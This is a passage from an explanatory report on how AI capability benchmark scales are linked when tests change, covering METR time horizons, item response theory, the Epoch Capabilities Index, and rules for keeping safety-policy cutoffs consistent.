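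The scatter matters much more. Leaving out any one model gives a converted cutoff between 137 and 165 minutes, and the 95 per cent interval for the line at that point runs from about 107 to 195. Interpolating between the two nearest models, o3 and GPT-5, instead of using the line gives 174. The conclusion that o3 falls below the cutoff is fairly safe, because its old score was below the old cutoff and any rising curve through the seven points would keep it there. But a new model with a horizon of 160 minutes would be above the cutoff by one reasonable method and below it by another.

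Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a similar line to seven models and got a slope of 1.206, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.021 to 1.390. He used values from August 2026, after METR had corrected its calculation, which probably explains the difference from 1.261. A slope of exactly 1 would mean that a single factor converts every score, and his interval only just excludes it. He estimates that METR, which retested 14 models, would need about 31 with scores on both suites to detect a 10 per cent departure from 1 reliably, assuming the same scatter. He advises choosing overlapping models that cover the whole range of the old scale and come from different developers.

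### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Linear equating works with total scores. Item response theory works with individual questions, and estimates how hard each one is at the same time as how able each test-taker is. A common version gives the chance p of a correct answer as

p = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b the question's difficulty. The number a sets how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of guessing right. With a = 1 and c = 0, this is the Rasch model. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers at once, so two people can be compared even if they answered different questions, provided that other people or questions connect them.

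In the Rasch version, if all the old tasks have difficulty 0, a model that solves 73 per cent of them has an ability of 1. If the same model solves half of a set of new tasks, those tasks have a difficulty of 1. A policy with a cutoff of 73 per cent on the old tasks should therefore use 50 per cent on the new ones. This keeps the required ability fixed while the cutoff score changes, much as the time bureau in Paris kept astronomical time continuous in 1984 and let the zero line move.

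The zero of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so somebody has to set the zero by convention, as with longitude.

Shared questions also never behave exactly the same way in two tests. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), which covers question collections that keep growing, notes that exact agreement is unrealistic and unnecessary for a valid comparison. Fithian applied item response theory to METR's tasks and got time horizons that predicted unseen results better than the standard ones.

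### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same idea to put many AI benchmarks on one scale. The method paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treats each whole benchmark as if it were one exam question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations had a score. The fit uses overlapping results to compare models that never took the same test. If model X beat model Y on one benchmark, and Y beat model Z on another, the fit can place X above Z.

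The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two models fix its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as ice and boiling water once fixed the Celsius scale. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included, because a score near either end gives little information about where the model belongs on the scale.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example that shows how to carry a cutoff from one benchmark to another. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. A cutoff of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI corresponds to an index value of

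145.4 + ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.21 = 152.0

A model at 152 should score about 63 per cent on WeirdML. Keeping the cutoff at 80 per cent on that test would raise the effective threshold to about 162.7.

Even a cutoff on the index itself could drift, because Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes keeping the two fixed models at 130 and 150 as a "rough plan", and other models' scores can still move. If new benchmarks shrank the estimated gap between the two fixed models by 10 per cent but left a stronger model's estimated lead over GPT-5, the model fixed at 150, the same, rescaling would raise the stronger model's score from 160 to about 161 even though the model hadn't changed.

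A simpler way to link scales is to match percentiles. If 90 per cent of models score below the cutoff on one scale, the cutoff on the other is set where 90 per cent score below it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which AI models academic papers test, used the percentiles of its own collection of papers to convert a threshold on Epoch AI's index to two other scales. This method needs no theory of ability, but the result depends on the collection, because the same percentile in a stronger group means a higher level of ability.

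### When linking fails

All these methods work best when there is only one kind of ability, and the method paper's own data show how far that is from true. The paper includes a formula that predicts METR's time horizon from the capability score, and its predictions fit fairly well overall. The table applies the formula to four models. METR may have run them at different settings, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

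| Model | Time horizon predicted from the index (minutes) | Measured by METR, old suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 181 | 138 |

Both Anthropic models did better on METR's tasks than their general capability suggests, and both OpenAI models did worse. If a company had set its cutoff at one hour, Claude Opus 4 would have fallen below it on the index and above it on METR's tasks. Epoch AI found a second pattern in benchmark scores, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, and called it "Claudiness".

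*A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, a post on LessWrong, scores each model on four abilities instead of one. That should describe the models better, but policymakers would then have to decide how to combine four numbers into one decision. A dangerous skill may also not track general ability, and Epoch AI's separate scores for software engineering and mathematics would not show much about a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

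Leaked tasks also distort the link. If models have seen the shared tasks in training, they score higher on those tasks than their ability warrants, so the unseen new tasks look harder by comparison. Testers would then set the new cutoff too low and accidentally make the policy stricter. Keeping tasks private helps prevent this, but 34 of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite are public. Leaving those out changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, which METR suspected was due to real skill rather than a leak, though the two are hard to tell apart.

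Old models also disappear when their developers withdraw them. Costa proposes retesting a fixed panel of models with open weights, which anyone can keep and run again. METR has measured several such models on the old suite, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but none of the 35 open models in Costa's sample has a time horizon in the METR data he used. New models would have to be added to an open panel as models improve, or it would soon be too weak to link the hardest tasks.

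Saturation is probably the worst problem, because it affects the models that a safety policy is about. In the Rasch model, the information a task provides about an AI model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task the AI model solves half the time, but 0.0196 for one it solves 98 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 13 times as many of the easier tasks for the same precision. Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because so few models do well on them. Epoch AI's researchers think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

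*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes extending a scale whenever a model falls outside the range of the existing tasks. A program generates new tasks near the limit of the model's ability and links them to the scale. But each extension adds error. The conversion from 120 minutes to 145 has a standard error of about 12 per cent. Even if nobody made a mistake, the error after four independent links of that quality would be about 26 per cent.

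According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks to its version of the index, and the overlap with Epoch AI's public data is too sparse to compare the two sets of scores directly. If a poor link stretched the top of a scale by 20 per cent, steady progress would look 20 per cent faster once models reached that part. This matters for an actual threshold because a company trying to decide whether progress had doubled could mistake some of that stretch for acceleration.

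### Rules for changing a test

Better statistics will not help much if a company can choose among them after seeing a result. Procedural rules can limit that choice, and the simplest is to attach every cutoff to a named version of the test. A policy might specify 120 minutes on Time Horizon 1.0 and 145 on 1.1, much as doctors use a PSA cutoff of 4.0 with one calibration and 3.1 with another. METR already labels its versions, although it sets no cutoffs. But its correction of March 2026 changed the results without changing the version number, so the label has to cover the calculation as well as the tasks. Even with a complete label, somebody still has to link the old and new versions to find the right new cutoff.

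Reporting both results for a while provides the data for that. METR did this for some models in January 2026, and Anthropic ran both task tests and staff surveys on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The company also needs a rule for when the tests disagree. A cautious one is to act if either result reaches its cutoff. If the old cutoff corresponds to an ability of 60 and the new one to 40, the company would act at 40 during the overlap, so the change cannot loosen the policy. The overlap must be short if the old test is saturated, because every new model would exceed the old cutoff and the rule would no longer distinguish between them.

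The decision rule should be in writing before anyone runs the new model. For METR's suites, a straight line gave a cutoff of 145 minutes and interpolation gave 174, so a company with a model at 160 could choose the result it preferred by choosing the method. Anthropic set a cutoff in advance for its survey on Opus 4.5 but not for the one on Opus 4.6. *Frontier Lag* followed a preregistered protocol, as medical trials do. Fixing a bad rule in advance does not help, though, and a fixed rule can oblige a company to act on a number that later proves wrong. METR found its statistical mistake only after publishing a year of results.

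Someone has to be able to correct errors, preferably someone with no stake in the outcome. The EU's computing-power threshold comes closest to this, since the European Parliament or the member states can block a change. Anthropic's policy has no such outside check. METR reviews some of the company's conclusions but doesn't approve the tests in advance.

Tests change too quickly even for Anthropic's own board to approve each one, so outside approval of every test would be difficult. A sensible compromise would be for outsiders to approve the linking method and the cutoff, and for testers to replace individual tasks freely. Even then, outsiders could not check a link if the company withheld the scores used to make it.

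Following these rules can keep a threshold where it was, but it doesn't show whether the threshold was in the right place. To find out, someone has to compare the cutoff with actual harm, as cancer researchers do when they follow men for decades after a PSA test. No AI company appears to have set a capability cutoff this way.

Waiting for catastrophes would be unacceptable and would provide little information. A year without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about three a year. Also, if a company restricts every model that reaches a threshold, nobody learns how those models would have behaved without restrictions, so a threshold that is too strict could stay in place indefinitely.

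Smaller incidents are more common and could provide earlier evidence. The EU AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. To use those reports to set a cutoff, regulators would have to keep the definition of a serious incident stable. Otherwise, a rise in the count might only reflect a change in what companies report.
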